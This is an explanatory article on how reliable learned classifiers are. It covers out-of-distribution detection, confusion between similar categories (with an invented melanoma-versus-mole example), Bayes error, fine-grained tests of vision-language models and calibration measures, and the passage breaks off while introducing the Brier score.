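# Reliability of learned classifiers on similar categories and unfamiliar inputs

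## Classifiers, unfamiliar inputs and three meanings of reliability

A classifier is a program that assigns each input to one category from a fixed list. A spam filter sorts e-mail into wanted and unwanted, and a diagnostic classifier might sort photographs of skin into a handful of diseases. The sorting rules of a learned classifier are not written by hand but adjusted by a training procedure until they reproduce, as nearly as possible, the labels that people gave to a large set of examples. Many learned classifiers are neural networks, programs with a very large number of values (weights) that are adjusted during training. Learned classifiers tend to do well on inputs that resemble the training examples, but less well where two categories look alike. They can go badly wrong on a kind of input that the training examples did not include, because the program must still assign it a category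 from the list.

### From input to label

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, treat a classifying network as two parts in sequence. A feature extractor turns the input into features, the numbers that the network computes just before its last layer. The last layer then combines the features into one raw score, or logit, for each category. A function called softmax converts the logits $z_1, \dots, z_K$ of the $K$ categories into probabilities:

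$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j}}$$

The category with the largest probability becomes the label, and that largest probability is the classifier's confidence.

Suppose a network that knows cats, dogs and rabbits computes logits of 3, 2 and −1 for a photograph. The exponentials are about 20.1, 7.4 and 0.4, which add up to 27.8, so the probabilities are 72%, 27% and 1%. The label is "cat", with a confidence of 72%. The three probabilities always sum to one, which leaves no share for "none of these". They depend only on the differences between logits, so logits of −7, −8 and −11, each ten lower, would give the same probabilities.

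High confidence is easy to produce. In *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) fed random noise to a small network that classifies handwritten digits, and its mean confidence was 91%. They attribute this to the exponential in softmax, which can turn a modest difference between logits into a large difference between probabilities.

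Training uses the same probabilities to compute a loss for each example, usually $-\ln p_y$, where $p_y$ is the probability that the network gives to the correct label $y$. If the photograph above does show a cat, the loss is 0.33; if the network had given "cat" a probability of 99%, it would be 0.01. Training then adjusts the weights to reduce the average loss, which requires moving probability from the wrong listed labels to the right one. A feature that separates cats from dogs helps with this, but a feature that separates both from airplanes does not. This is why Li and colleagues warn that a cat-and-dog classifier may confidently mislabel an airplane that shares some feature the classifier used to tell the two animals apart.

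This argument about what training rewards does not prove that a network never learns anything more, and a network that separates a thousand categories needs many more features than one that separates two. Li and colleagues accept that larger models and broader training data help, though slowly on the hard cases.

### Familiar and unfamiliar inputs

The training distribution describes how often each kind of input $x$ and each label $y$ occur together in the source of the training examples. An input from that source is in-distribution (ID), and an input from another source is out-of-distribution (OOD). Most classifiers are built on the assumption that inputs in use come from the training distribution, which Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2021) call the closed-world assumption in *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection*. This assumption can fail in several ways that need different remedies.

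Under covariate shift, the inputs change in appearance or frequency ($p(x)$ changes), but the correct label for each input stays the same ($p(y \mid x)$ does not change). *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (2024) gives the example of a vision system deployed at night. The objects may all be of familiar kinds, but they look different, and performance may drop.

Label shift is a change in how common the categories are, $p(y)$, without a change in what each category looks like, $p(x \mid y)$. *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (Lipton, Wang and Smola, 2018) gives the hypothetical example of a pneumonia classifier trained in August on chest X-rays of patients of whom 0.1% had the disease. In January it reports pneumonia in 5% of patients. Pneumonia looks the same on an X-ray as it did in summer, but more people have it. If a finding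 were, hypothetically, 200 times as common in patients with pneumonia as in others, Bayes' rule would give a patient with that finding a 17% chance of pneumonia at a prevalence of 0.1% and a 91% chance at a prevalence of 5%. A classifier that learned the August prevalence would still give 17% in January.

An unknown class is a category absent from training, so that no label on the list is right. Its appearance also goes by the name of semantic shift. The example of Yang and colleagues is a food classifier to which a user uploads a selfie. They want the system to reject the picture, since any dish it names will be wrong. (The same survey uses "label shift" for the arrival of new classes, which is not the sense above.)

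Inputs of unknown classes differ in how much they resemble the known ones. For the food classifier, the selfie is far-OOD because it has little in common with any known class, while a photograph of a regional stew missing from the list would be near-OOD. Near-OOD inputs are generally harder to detect, though this comparison depends on how "near" is defined. In *OpenOOD v1.5*, a widely used benchmark, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023) sort the test sets by content when there are few known classes. For ten classes of animals and vehicles, pictures of apples and bottles count as near, and digits and textures as far. They found no clear way to do this for ImageNet, whose 1,000 categories are very diverse, so they sorted its test sets by how badly detectors performed on them, which makes the near sets harder by definition.

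These distinctions are even harder to draw in medicine. One test in *OpenMIBOOD* (Gutbrod, Rauber and colleagues, 2025) uses a classifier that separates brain scans of people with Alzheimer's disease from scans of cognitively normal people. Scans from a different model of MRI machine are a covariate shift, brains with stroke lesions are near-OOD, and scans of the heart are far-OOD. CT scans of the same patients are technically a covariate shift, since their correct labels have not changed, but the benchmark classes them as near-OOD because CT shows brain tissue so differently that nobody could expect the classifier to work.

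Researchers also disagree about what a detector of unfamiliar inputs should flag. Zhang and colleagues count inputs under covariate shift as ID because a blurry dog is still a dog and the classifier should recognise it. Gutbrod and colleagues reply that medical training data are often too scarce for a classifier to cope with a new machine, and that a warning may then be more useful than an attempted answer. Both positions are reasonable, and the choice depends on how well the classifier handles such inputs. Because definitions differ, "OOD" in a published result often refers only to unknown classes.

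### Three questions about one answer

When a classifier returns "cat, 72%", a user can ask whether the label is correct, whether the probability is calibrated, and whether the input belongs to any known class. The probability is calibrated if about 72 of every 100 answers given with that confidence are correct. People use "reliable" for a good answer to any of these three questions, and the meanings are easy to confuse.

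Accuracy is the share of inputs that get the correct label. Calibration has separate measures, such as the expected calibration error (ECE), which averages the gap between confidence and accuracy. Judging whether an input belongs requires a score that should be high for familiar inputs and low for unfamiliar ones. The classifier's confidence can serve as this score. The classifier then accepts inputs that score at or above a threshold and rejects the rest.

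Researchers usually grade such a score by its AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which plots the trade-off between the two kinds of error at every threshold. As Hendrycks and Gimpel explain, the AUROC is the probability that a random ID input scores higher than a random OOD input. It is 1 for a perfect score and 0.5 for a coin flip. A second measure, FPR95, is the share of OOD inputs that pass when the threshold is set to let 95% of ID inputs pass, so lower values are better.

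Suppose 20 familiar and 10 unfamiliar inputs score as follows.

| Score | Familiar inputs | Unfamiliar inputs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.90 | 16 | 0 |
| 0.70 | 0 | 3 |
| 0.60 | 3 | 0 |
| 0.20 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.10 | 0 | 6 |

There are 20 × 10 = 200 pairs of one familiar and one unfamiliar input. The six unfamiliar inputs at 0.10 score below all 20 familiar ones, which gives 120 correctly ordered pairs. The three at 0.70 score below the 16 familiar inputs at 0.90, which adds 48. The one at 0.95 scores above every familiar input and adds none. The AUROC is therefore 168/200, or 0.84. For FPR95, the threshold must accept 19 of the 20 familiar inputs, which puts it at 0.60. Four of the ten unfamiliar inputs also pass, so the FPR95 is 40%, even though the AUROC sounds respectable.

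Published FPR95 figures may not be comparable, because the measure depends on which group counts as "positive". The definition here follows *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (2017), which counts ID inputs as positive. Zhang and colleagues count OOD inputs as positive, so their FPR95 is the share of familiar inputs that the system rejects when it catches 95% of the unfamiliar ones. In the small example this would be 100%, since catching the intruder at 0.95 means rejecting everything. The AUROC is the same under both conventions. Neither measure accounts for how rare unfamiliar inputs are. If one input in 1,000 is unfamiliar and the threshold accepts 95% of the familiar ones, the system rejects about 50 familiar inputs and at most one unfamiliar input.

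### How the answers come apart

A classifier can label known classes accurately yet be almost unable to detect unknown ones. Li and colleagues trained a network on photographs of airplanes, cats and trucks, and it labelled 95% of test images correctly. They then showed it dogs and scored each input by how far its features lay from those of the training classes. The score reached an AUROC of 0.537, barely above chance, because training had not required the network to tell dogs from cats, and their features overlapped almost entirely.

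*FLINT* (2026) reports a similar result outside photography. Its classifier uses traces of 5G radio traffic to infer which of three families of neural network a group of devices is training together. It does well on these known families, with an average F1 score of 0.909 (F1 combines missed cases and false alarms, and its maximum is 1). But with a confidence threshold that kept about 90% of known inputs, it rejected only 11.1% of inputs from other families, about the same as rejecting one input in ten at random.

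Several earlier studies found that more accurate classifiers tend to be better at detecting unfamiliar inputs. Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026), in *One Model, Many Behaviors*, object that those studies compared networks of different designs and sizes, so accuracy was not the only thing that varied. They took 56 networks of a single design, all trained on ImageNet but by different methods, and averaged the AUROC of 21 detection methods over eight sets of unfamiliar images. Detection improved with accuracy up to the level of the standard training method, about 76% (rank correlation 0.38), and declined very slightly beyond it (−0.08). The decline is too small to be strong evidence that higher accuracy harms detection, but the result casts doubt on the hope that further gains in accuracy will by themselves improve it.

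A classifier's labels can be unreliable even when its probabilities are accurate, and vice versa. If a collection is half cats and half dogs, a program that labels every picture "cat" with 50% probability has exactly the right probabilities, but its labels are no better than guessing. A program that labels 95% of pictures correctly but always gives a probability of 99.9% has good labels, but its probabilities are too high.

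Good calibration on familiar inputs does not ensure good detection of unfamiliar ones. In experiments in *Foundations of Reliable Inference* (2026), adding a training term that rewarded calibration improved calibration on ID data but did not help the network detect OOD inputs. *VOLTA* (2026) found the reverse in networks trained on ten classes of small photographs and tested against images from another collection. Two methods detected the unfamiliar images relatively well, with AUROCs of 0.84 and 0.86, but were considerably worse calibrated than the method the paper proposes. Their ECE was above 0.04, which means that their confidence differed from their accuracy by more than four percentage points on average. Whether a gap of that size matters depends on the use.

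Finally, detecting an unfamiliar input does not produce a correct label for it. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes a medical classifier that declines to answer on every image from a new scanner. It detects the change and avoids mislabeling those images, but it is useless to the hospital that bought the scanner.

A test can also leave out inputs that belong to none of the categories a classifier was trained on. The ISIC 2019 challenge, a public benchmark for classifying skin lesions from magnified photographs, has eight diagnoses in its training data and a ninth category, "unknown", that occurs only in the test. *Adaptive class rebalancing and spatial-aware metadata fusion for long-tailed skin lesion classification* reports that 2,047 of the 8,238 test images are unknown. A program that can only name the eight diagnoses gets all of these wrong, so its accuracy on the full test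 is at most about 75%. *Calibration-Aware Heterogeneous Multimodal Ensemble for Multi-Class Skin Lesion Diagnosis* removed the unknown images and scored its method on the other 6,191. That is a fair test of a method designed for eight diagnoses, but the resulting accuracy doesn't measure how the method would handle images from the ninth category.

### A worked case: three kinds of skin lesion

Similar categories also make skin lesions hard to classify. *Confidence-Uncertainty Boundary Calibration for Bayesian Deep Learning in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) notes that even experienced dermatologists find it hard to tell melanoma, a dangerous cancer, from benign pigmented lesions. The following example is invented and uses round numbers to keep the arithmetic easy. A classifier sorts lesions into three kinds: melanomas, atypical moles (moles of irregular appearance that are not cancers) and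 seborrhoeic keratoses (harmless, wart-like growths). Its test set holds 10,000 images, all of these three kinds. Each row of the table shows how the classifier labelled the lesions of one true kind.

| True kind | Called melanoma | Called mole | Called keratosis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Melanoma | 800 | 190 | 10 | 1,000 |
| Atypical mole | 200 | 3,760 | 40 | 4,000 |
| Seborrhoeic keratosis | 10 | 50 | 4,940 | 5,000 |
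| Total | 1,010 | 4,000 | 4,990 | 10,000 |

The correct answers lie on the diagonal: 800 + 3,760 + 4,940 = 9,500 of 10,000, an overall accuracy of 95%.

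## Why similar categories are confused

In most of the 500 wrong answers, the classifier confused moles with melanomas. The table above is a confusion matrix, in which each number off the diagonal is the count of one kind of mistake. The classifier labeled 190 melanomas as moles and 200 moles as melanomas. These 390 errors are 78% of the total. It confused moles with keratoses 90 times and melanomas with keratoses 20 times.

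Recall and precision measure how well a classifier handles a single category. Recall, read along a row, is the share of a category's true members that the classifier finds. It is 94% for moles and 98.8% for keratoses but 80% for melanoma (800 of 1,000), so the classifier misses one melanoma in five despite an overall accuracy of 95%. Precision, read down a column, is the share of answers with a given label that are correct. It is 79% for melanoma (800 of 1,010), 94% for moles and 99% for keratoses.

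Precision depends on how common each category is. Suppose a clinic sees the same moles and keratoses but only 100 melanomas instead of 1,000. The classifier still detects 80% of the melanomas and labels 210 harmless lesions as melanoma, so its precision falls to 80 of 290, or 28%. Its overall accuracy rises to 96.5% because the hardest category is rarer.

Pairs of categories of different sizes can be compared by the share of lesions with the wrong label, counting only lesions that belong to one of the two categories and received one of the two labels. This share is 7.9% for melanoma and mole (390 of 4,950 lesions), 1.0% for mole and keratosis, and 0.3% for melanoma and keratosis.

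There are four possible causes of the 390 errors. The photographs may not show the feature that distinguishes the two kinds of lesion. The doctors who labelled the photographs may disagree with each other. The network may not have learned the distinguishing feature even though the photographs show it. Or the training set may have contained too few melanomas. Several of these can be true at once, but they need different remedies. For example, a better camera won't correct bad labels, and adding more photographs won't help if none of them show the distinguishing feature.

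### Information missing from the input

Some errors are unavoidable. Ushio, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Practical estimation of the optimal classification error with soft labels and calibration*, define the Bayes error as the lowest error rate that any classifier could achieve on a given distribution. For two classes, let $\eta(x)$ be the probability that an input $x$ belongs to class 1. The best a classifier can do is to choose the more probable class, and it is then wrong with probability $\min\{\eta(x), 1-\eta(x)\}$. The Bayes error is the average of this quantity over all inputs:

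$$\text{Err}^* = \mathbb{E}\left[\min\{\eta(x),\, 1-\eta(x)\}\right]$$

If seven moles and three melanomas look identical in photographs, a classifier makes the fewest errors by labeling all ten as moles, which misclassifies the three melanomas.

A simple model shows how quickly the error falls as two categories move apart. Suppose the input is a single score, the two classes are equally common, and the scores of each class follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. The mean is 0 for class 0 and $d$ for class 1. A score $x$ is then more probable under class 1 than under class 0 by the factor

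$$\frac{p(x \mid 1)}{p(x \mid 0)} = \exp\left(dx - \frac{d^2}{2}\right)$$

This factor exceeds 1 when $x$ is greater than $d/2$, so the best threshold lies halfway between the means. A member of class 0 lands on the wrong side if its score is more than $d/2$ above its mean. By symmetry the same holds for class 1, and the error is

$$\text{Err}^* = \Phi(-d/2)$$

where $\Phi$ is the normal distribution function, the probability that a standard normal variable falls below a given value. The error is 31% at $d = 1$, 16% at $d = 2$ and 2.3% at $d = 4$.

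Moving the threshold does not reduce the overlap. If the scores in the running example were normal with equal variance, the melanoma and mole results would correspond to a $d$ of about 2.5. Lowering the threshold until the classifier found 95% of these melanomas would make it misclassify about 20% of the moles as melanoma, up from 5%. Adding a second measurement can help more. If two measurements each separate the classes by $d = 2$ and are independent within each class, together they give $d = \sqrt{2^2 + 2^2} \approx 2.8$, and the error falls from 16% with one measurement to 8% with both.

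However, the $d$ of 2.5 describes this network's score, which may use only part of the information in the photograph. The Bayes error of the photographs themselves could be much lower.

A classifier can be much less accurate when measurements are missing. *Calibrated Tree-Neural Fusion for Fine-Grained Vegetation Community Classification* (Datta, Sakib and Paul, 2026) sorted 1,833 locations in a Colorado watershed into 29 classes of vegetation, rock and other surfaces. Six numbers for each location described terrain and canopy height, measured from the air by laser, and two summarised greenness and moisture from reflected light. A model with only the laser data got 22% of test locations right, and a model with only the two light indices got 23%. The study's neural network, which received all eight numbers, reached 61%, and a larger system that combined it with six other models reached 80%.

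The full system made 74 errors in 370 test cases, and 27 of them came from five of the 406 possible pairs of classes. It confused fescue grassland and dry subalpine till (ground covered in glacial debris) eight times, more than any other pair, and alpine sandstone and alpine shale six times. Datta and colleagues attribute the pattern to overlapping ecological or surface characteristics. This is plausible, though the classifier might distinguish some of these pairs if it received the full spectrum of reflected light instead of two indices computed from it. The counts are also small. Two of the 29 classes had only four test cases each, so one more mistake in either class would lower its recall by 25 percentage points.

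### Labels that disagree

Wrong labels limit measured accuracy even when the inputs are clear. Ushio and colleagues describe two classes that never overlap but whose labels are sometimes wrong at random. If 5% of the labels are wrong, no classifier can be expected to agree with more than 95% of them, even if it is right about every input.

Disagreement between people can also be used to estimate the Bayes error. Several people label each input, and the share who choose class 1 replaces $\eta(x)$ in the formula above. With few labels per input, the estimate tends to be too low. If two people label a picture that is equally likely to belong to either class, half the time they agree and the estimated error is 0, and half the time they disagree and it is 0.5. The average estimate is 0.25, when it should be 0.5. The bias shrinks as the number of labels grows. Ushio and colleagues calculate that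 with about 50 labels per picture, it is at most 0.3 percentage points for a two-class version of CIFAR-10, a collection of very small photographs.

But the estimated Bayes error for these photographs was too high. It exceeded the error rate of a Vision Transformer, an image classifier that got only 0.05% of the test pictures wrong. A model can appear to do better than the Bayes error if it has trained on its test data, but Ushio and colleagues attribute this result to the labelling conditions. The people who gave the 50 labels saw the pictures at only 32 × 32 pixels, whereas the reference labels originated in web searches that had found the pictures at full size. The small pictures were hard for people but contained enough information for a network to recover the reference labels. Disagreement among doctors who look at photographs of moles is therefore evidence that the task is hard for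 those doctors, but not proof that the photographs lack the information needed to classify the moles.

### Telling the causes apart

Each cause suggests its own test.

| Suspected cause | Test | Result that supports it |
|---|---|---|
| The input lacks the information | Photograph the same lesions at higher resolution, or add another measurement, and retrain | Errors within the pair fall |
| The labels disagree | Ask several experts to relabel the confused cases independently | The experts split, or overturn the reference labels |
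| The network did not learn the feature | Freeze the features and train a new last layer to separate the pair | The new layer fails, though experts succeed with the same photographs |
| The rarer category had too few examples | Retrain with more and more examples and plot the error (a learning curve) | The error is still falling at the largest number |

None of these tests is conclusive alone. Expert relabelling is most informative when a more reliable method, such as a biopsy, can establish the correct label. If experts agree about a photograph but the biopsy shows they are wrong, the photograph probably lacks the information needed to distinguish the categories, and labelling photographs more carefully will not help.

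Training a new last layer is a test that needs little computation, because the rest of the network stays as it is. If the new layer can tell the two categories apart, the features already distinguish them, and the original network confused them because of how it turned features into labels. If it can't, the features may not contain the distinction, as with the earlier network whose features mixed up cats and dogs. The new layer may also fail because it can only add up features with fixed weights, while the distinction depends on a more complicated combination.

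Learning curves need the most care because adding training examples can change the class proportions. In the running example, moles are four times as common as melanomas, so a lesion whose appearance is equally typical of both has an 80% chance of being a mole. A classifier that maximises overall accuracy should call it a mole, however many melanomas it was trained on. Adding only melanomas to the training set changes the proportions and raises melanoma recall, even if the network learns nothing new about what melanomas look like. A fair learning curve therefore keeps the proportions fixed or compares recall at the same false-alarm rate.

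### Tests of vision-language models

Vision-language models write answers to questions about pictures. Most have a vision encoder that turns the picture into features, a language model that writes the answer, and a connector between the two. Researchers can test or replace these parts separately to find out where the model loses the distinction between similar categories.

Ghosh, Zhang and Schmidt (2026), in *Understanding the Fine-Grained Knowledge Capabilities of Vision-Language Models*, tested 15 models on four collections of photographs: flowers, pet breeds, dishes and the mixed categories of ImageNet. Each question offered the correct name and the four wrong names that a separate network matched most closely to the picture. These wrong names kept the task hard, so one vision encoder that identified 75.2% of the flowers from a list of 102 names identified only 78.3% from a list of five.

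The model Molmo answered 68.4% of the questions correctly. Its vision encoder, a version of CLIP (a network trained to match pictures with captions), scored 86.7% when it chose the names directly. Even the best model, Qwen2-VL, scored 4.6 points below its encoder. The encoders therefore captured distinctions that the models' answers did not reflect. General ability was also a poor guide to performance. Two models that both scored nearly 48% on ordinary questions about pictures differed by 19 points on these questions.

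To look for the cause, Ghosh and colleagues improved one model in steps, raising its score from 52.8% to 73.4%. Training on captioned pictures before the final stage added 5.1 points, a better language model another 5.1, and a better vision encoder 5.0. Training the language model as well as the connector during the caption stage added 5.4. The last two changes raised general question answering by only 1.2 and 0.4 points. Detailed captions written by people worked no better than captions copied from the web.

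A gap of 12 points remained between this model and a version of Qwen2-VL with the same final training. Ghosh and colleagues attribute the gap mainly to the amount of data in the caption stage, where Qwen2-VL had 1.4 trillion tokens (pieces of text or image) and their model had a few hundred million. They lacked the resources to test this, and the two models also differ in design. The 15 models are small and fairly old, so their scores indicate little about how well current systems perform, but their age does not affect the comparison between a model and its own encoder.

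Yu, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Large Vision-Language Models on Fine-Grained Image Tasks*, tested how accuracy changes as categories get finer, using 1.01 million questions about 280,000 images. On photographs of birds, the model InternVL3 chose the right class (such as bird or insect) 99.8% of the time, the right genus (such as albatross or gull) 90.8% of the time, and the right species 61.2% of the time. When asked whether a named species was correct, it was right 62.5% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The wrong options also became more similar at each step, since the alternatives to a species came from the same genus, so the decline reflects similarity as much as the fineness of the label.

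The newest test, reported in *How Finely Can Vision-Language Models See Biology?* (Rayeed, Ma and colleagues, 2026), had the same result for a much wider range of organisms. It covered 18 models and 100,000 pictures of 3,403 species. Accuracy in naming the organisms fell from 72% for the phylum, the broadest group, to 12% for the scientific name. The best general model scored 73% for the class and 27% for the scientific name, while BioCLIP-2, a network built to identify organisms, scored 87% and 54%. The comparison may overstate BioCLIP-2's advantage, because the pictures came from the collection its developers assembled for training.

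Yu and colleagues also used the new-last-layer test, and their results depended on the subject. On a collection of remote-sensing images, a new layer on the features of the model LLaVA reached 94.8% accuracy, while LLaVA itself answered 60.3% of multiple-choice questions correctly. On a skin disease collection, the figures were 81.3% and 41.8%. They conclude that in specialised fields the models' features distinguish the categories, but the models cannot connect them to the right names. The new layer had the advantage of being trained on labelled examples from the same collection. But LLaVA also improved substantially with such training, which supports their explanation.

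They draw the opposite conclusion for aircraft, where another model answered 94.8% of multiple-choice questions correctly but a new layer trained on its features was only 62.1% accurate. This gap is weaker evidence of poor features than it seems, because the layer had to choose among all the aircraft types, while the model chose among only a few options.

Other results suggest that the models often miss the details that distinguish similar categories. InternVL3 identified the shape of a bird's tail correctly in 10% of cases and the colour of its wings in 30%. In another test, Rayeed and colleagues gave models two photographs and asked whether they showed the same individual animal. In the hardest set, different animals looked alike except for their markings, and photographs of the same animal looked as different as possible. Seventeen of the 18 models did worse than chance, as one would expect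 if they judged by overall resemblance and ignored the markings.

The evidence on rare categories is less clear. LLaVA's accuracy on yes-or-no questions ranged from nearly 90% for some bird species to about 30% for others. After further training with equal numbers of each species, it did well on all of them, so it was able to learn every species. Almost none of the species, common or rare, had appeared in LLaVA's original picture training, so Yu and colleagues trace much of the unevenness to what the underlying language model had learned from text. The experiment does not separate the effect of balanced training from the effect of seeing labelled birds at all.

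In tests on two image collections, CLIP's errors came more often from confusing similar-looking categories than from relying on the background instead of the object. *Concept Regions Matter* (Agarwal, Karanam and Gandhi, 2025) masked groups of image patches to find which ones had produced each wrong answer. On ImageNet, 46.6% of errors were confusions between similar-looking categories, such as a chimpanzee and a siamang, and 9.1% were caused by the background. On a collection of animals in usual and unusual settings, the figures were 60.4% and 6.7%. A language model, GPT-4o, decided which categories counted as similar, so the exact shares depend on its classifications, but the difference is large.

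### Remedies and their limits

The simplest remedy for a feature that a network never learned is to train the network with labels that require the feature, such as the names of breeds instead of just "dog". Yu and colleagues tested finer labels on LLaVA's connector. The connector's usual training, on loosely worded captions, had made its features worse at separating similar categories. A new last layer lost 3.4 points on average across five collections. With captions that named the exact breed or model, the layer regained 2.6 points on dogs and 1.7 on cars. After the full model's final training, its answers improved by only 0.7 points for birds and 1.1 to 1.2 for dogs and cars.

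Training on fine labels can also weaken a model's other abilities. Further training on fine categories alone lowered the score of a finished version of another model, InternVL, on questions about documents from 42.4% to 20.4%. Mixing the fine categories with general material in equal parts kept the document score at 41.1%, with about the same accuracy on birds.

Making a network larger does little by itself to help it distinguish similar categories. Two successive increases in the size of one vision encoder improved its accuracy on such categories by 0.6 and 0.3 points. Rayeed and colleagues found that larger models mostly improved on the broad groups they already handled well.

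A more direct approach is to train on the confusions. Shao, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *CAPT*, noticed that such mistakes tend to repeat. One model misclassified terriers as bulldogs 30 times but rarely as anything else. Their method stores the pictures a model misclassifies, sorted by the wrong category it gave them. It then trains additional components on the confused pairs, using written descriptions of what the two categories share and how they differ. The method corrected 50.7% of the stored mistakes.

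The gain in overall accuracy was far smaller. Averaged over 11 collections, accuracy on the categories used in training was 87.4%, compared with 87.0% for the strongest earlier method. On new categories it was 80.9%, compared with 80.7%, and on new types of aircraft it fell by 1.5 points. If the method had corrected half of all errors without causing others, the error rate on the training categories would have dropped from 13.0% to about 6.5%, but it dropped only to 12.6%. Either the corrections did not carry over to new pictures, or new mistakes replaced the old ones. The correction rate that Shao and colleagues report is therefore a poor guide to how much accuracy a user would gain.

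In hierarchical fallback, a classifier that cannot separate two categories gives a broader answer that covers both. The categories form a tree, and the probability of a group is the sum of its members' probabilities. The classifier gives the most specific answer whose probability reaches a chosen threshold. Suppose the threshold is 90% and the classifier assigns a lesion probabilities of 50% for mole, 45% for melanoma and 5% for keratosis. No single label reaches 90%, so the classifier answers "mole or melanoma", which has a probability of 95%. If the classifier in the running example always used this broader group, it would make 110 errors in 10,000, an accuracy of 98.9%.

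Scores for such a system should give some credit for a near miss. Rayeed and colleagues use a measure that compares the depth of the deepest group containing both the answer $\hat{y}$ and the truth $y$ with the depths of the two themselves:

$$\text{similarity} = \frac{2 \times \text{depth of shared group}}{\text{depth of } \hat{y} + \text{depth of } y}$$

If phylum is level 1 and species level 6, a wrong species in the right genus (level 5) scores 10/12, or 0.83. A species that shares only the phylum scores 0.17.

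Broader groups do not help a classifier choose between the classes within them. Datta and colleagues used five broad groups to try to improve predictions of their 29 fine labels, raising the probability of each class according to the probability of its group. Leaving the groups out worked best on their validation data. The adjustment multiplies the probabilities of all classes in a group by the same factor, so it cannot change which of those classes ranks first.

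The benefit of fallback also depends on how accurate and useful the broad answers are. The best general model in the test by Rayeed and colleagues named the wrong class for about 27% of the organisms. A correct broad answer is useful only if the user would act the same way for every member of the group. A survey of bird numbers may be able to use "albatross", but "mole or melanoma" does not settle whether a patient has cancer, and "building" does not help someone who must distinguish a school from the military compound beside it. The rule also relies on the stated probabilities being accurate. If answers given at 95% are right only 80% of the time, the classifier will give a specific label when it should have given a broader one.

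## Whether a stated probability can be trusted

Checking a classifier's stated probabilities requires many predictions, because a single lesion either is a melanoma or is not. The check groups predictions with similar stated probabilities and compares those probabilities with the fraction of predictions that were right. Because a classifier outputs a probability for every category, predictions can be grouped in several ways, and a classifier can pass the check with one grouping but fail it with another.

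### Four definitions of calibration

Let $\hat{y}$ be the label that the classifier chooses, $\hat{p}$ its confidence in that label, and $Y$ the true label. Most published figures rest on the definition in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017), which now usually goes by the name of confidence calibration:

$$P(Y = \hat{y} \mid \hat{p} = c) = c$$

A classifier is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is correct. For example, 90% of the answers it gives with 90% confidence should be correct. This definition pools all labels, so overconfidence in one label can cancel out underconfidence in another.

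Gupta and Ramdas (2021), in *Top-label calibration and multiclass-to-binary reductions*, make the same demand of each label $k$ separately and call this top-label calibration:

$$P(Y = \hat{y} \mid \hat{p} = c,\ \hat{y} = k) = c$$

"Top-label Calibration and Multiclass-to-binary Reductions" argues that a patient who hears "mole, 90%" wants to know how often that particular answer is right, not how often answers at 90% are right in general. Top-label calibration therefore requires the stated confidence to match the accuracy for each predicted label separately. (Some papers use the term as another name for confidence calibration, which pools the labels.) It still ignores how the classifier divides the remaining probability among the labels it did not choose. The other 10% might be split evenly between melanoma and keratosis when all the lesions that are not moles are melanomas.

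Classwise calibration checks the probability $p_k$ of each category, whether or not the classifier chose it:

$$P(Y = k \mid p_k = q) = q$$

Even when one in ten of all lesions with a stated melanoma probability of 10% is a melanoma, the true rate may vary with the probabilities the classifier gives to other classes. The rate could be 15% for lesions that the classifier calls moles and 5% for those it calls keratoses, and it would still average 10% if the two groups were the same size.

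Complete calibration applies to the whole list of probabilities at once:

$$P(Y = k \mid p_1 = q_1, \dots, p_K = q_K) = q_k \quad \text{for every } k$$

A classifier's full list of probabilities is calibrated if, among cases given the same list, each category occurs as often as its listed probability. Gupta and Ramdas call this infeasible to achieve or verify with even four or five categories. Checking it requires enough test cases for each list to measure how often each category occurs. If the classifier rounded its probabilities to the nearest tenth, there would be 66 possible lists for three categories, 1,001 for five and 92,378 for ten.

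Some uses do depend on complete calibration. Correcting a classifier for label shift requires the new class frequencies. When they are unknown, a standard method estimates them from the classifier's probabilities. Zhang, Batista and Kanhere (2026), in *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update*, note that this method needs complete calibration to estimate the frequencies correctly.

A perfectly calibrated classifier can still be as useless as the earlier program that labelled every picture "cat" at 50%. Kull, Kängsepp and colleagues (2019) point out in *Beyond temperature scaling* that a classifier is almost perfectly calibrated if it predicts the overall class frequencies for every input.

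### Computing the calibration error

To compute the ECE, a tester sorts $n$ predictions into $M$ groups by confidence, compares each group's accuracy with its mean confidence, and averages the gaps in proportion to the number of predictions $n_m$ in each group:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{n_m}{n}\left|\text{accuracy}_m - \text{confidence}_m\right|$$

Here is an invented test with 1,000 predictions.

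| Confidence range | Predictions | Mean confidence | Correct | Accuracy | Gap | Share × gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5–0.6 | 100 | 0.55 | 70 | 0.70 | 0.15 | 0.015 |
| 0.6–0.7 | 100 | 0.65 | 50 | 0.50 | 0.15 | 0.015 |
| 0.8–0.9 | 200 | 0.85 | 160 | 0.80 | 0.05 | 0.010 |
| 0.9–1.0 | 600 | 0.95 | 540 | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.030 |

The last column adds up to an ECE of 0.07. If the tester merges the two lowest groups, the merged group's mean confidence and accuracy are both 0.60, so the two gaps cancel and the ECE drops to 0.04, even though the classifier has not changed.

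Very small groups cause the opposite problem. Suppose a classifier always states 80% and is right 80% of the time, so its calibration is perfect. With one prediction per group, the gap is 0.2 for each right answer and 0.8 for each wrong one, and the ECE is 0.32. Larger groups reduce this effect but do not remove it. In a group of 100 predictions, chance typically shifts the observed accuracy by about 3 percentage points if the true accuracy is 90%, and by about 5 if it is 50%.

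Chance therefore raises the ECE more for less accurate classifiers, which can change which of two classifiers has the lower ECE. When Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues compared networks of one family in *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021), the more accurate ones had a higher or lower ECE depending on the number of groups. Guo and colleagues used 15 groups of equal width, while Minderer and colleagues used 100 groups with equal numbers of predictions, so the ECEs in the two papers can't be compared directly.

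### Scores that also reward discrimination

The Brier score and log loss need no groups. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the stated probabilities and the outcome, where $y_{ik}$ is 1 if input $i$ belongs to category $k$ and 0 otherwise:

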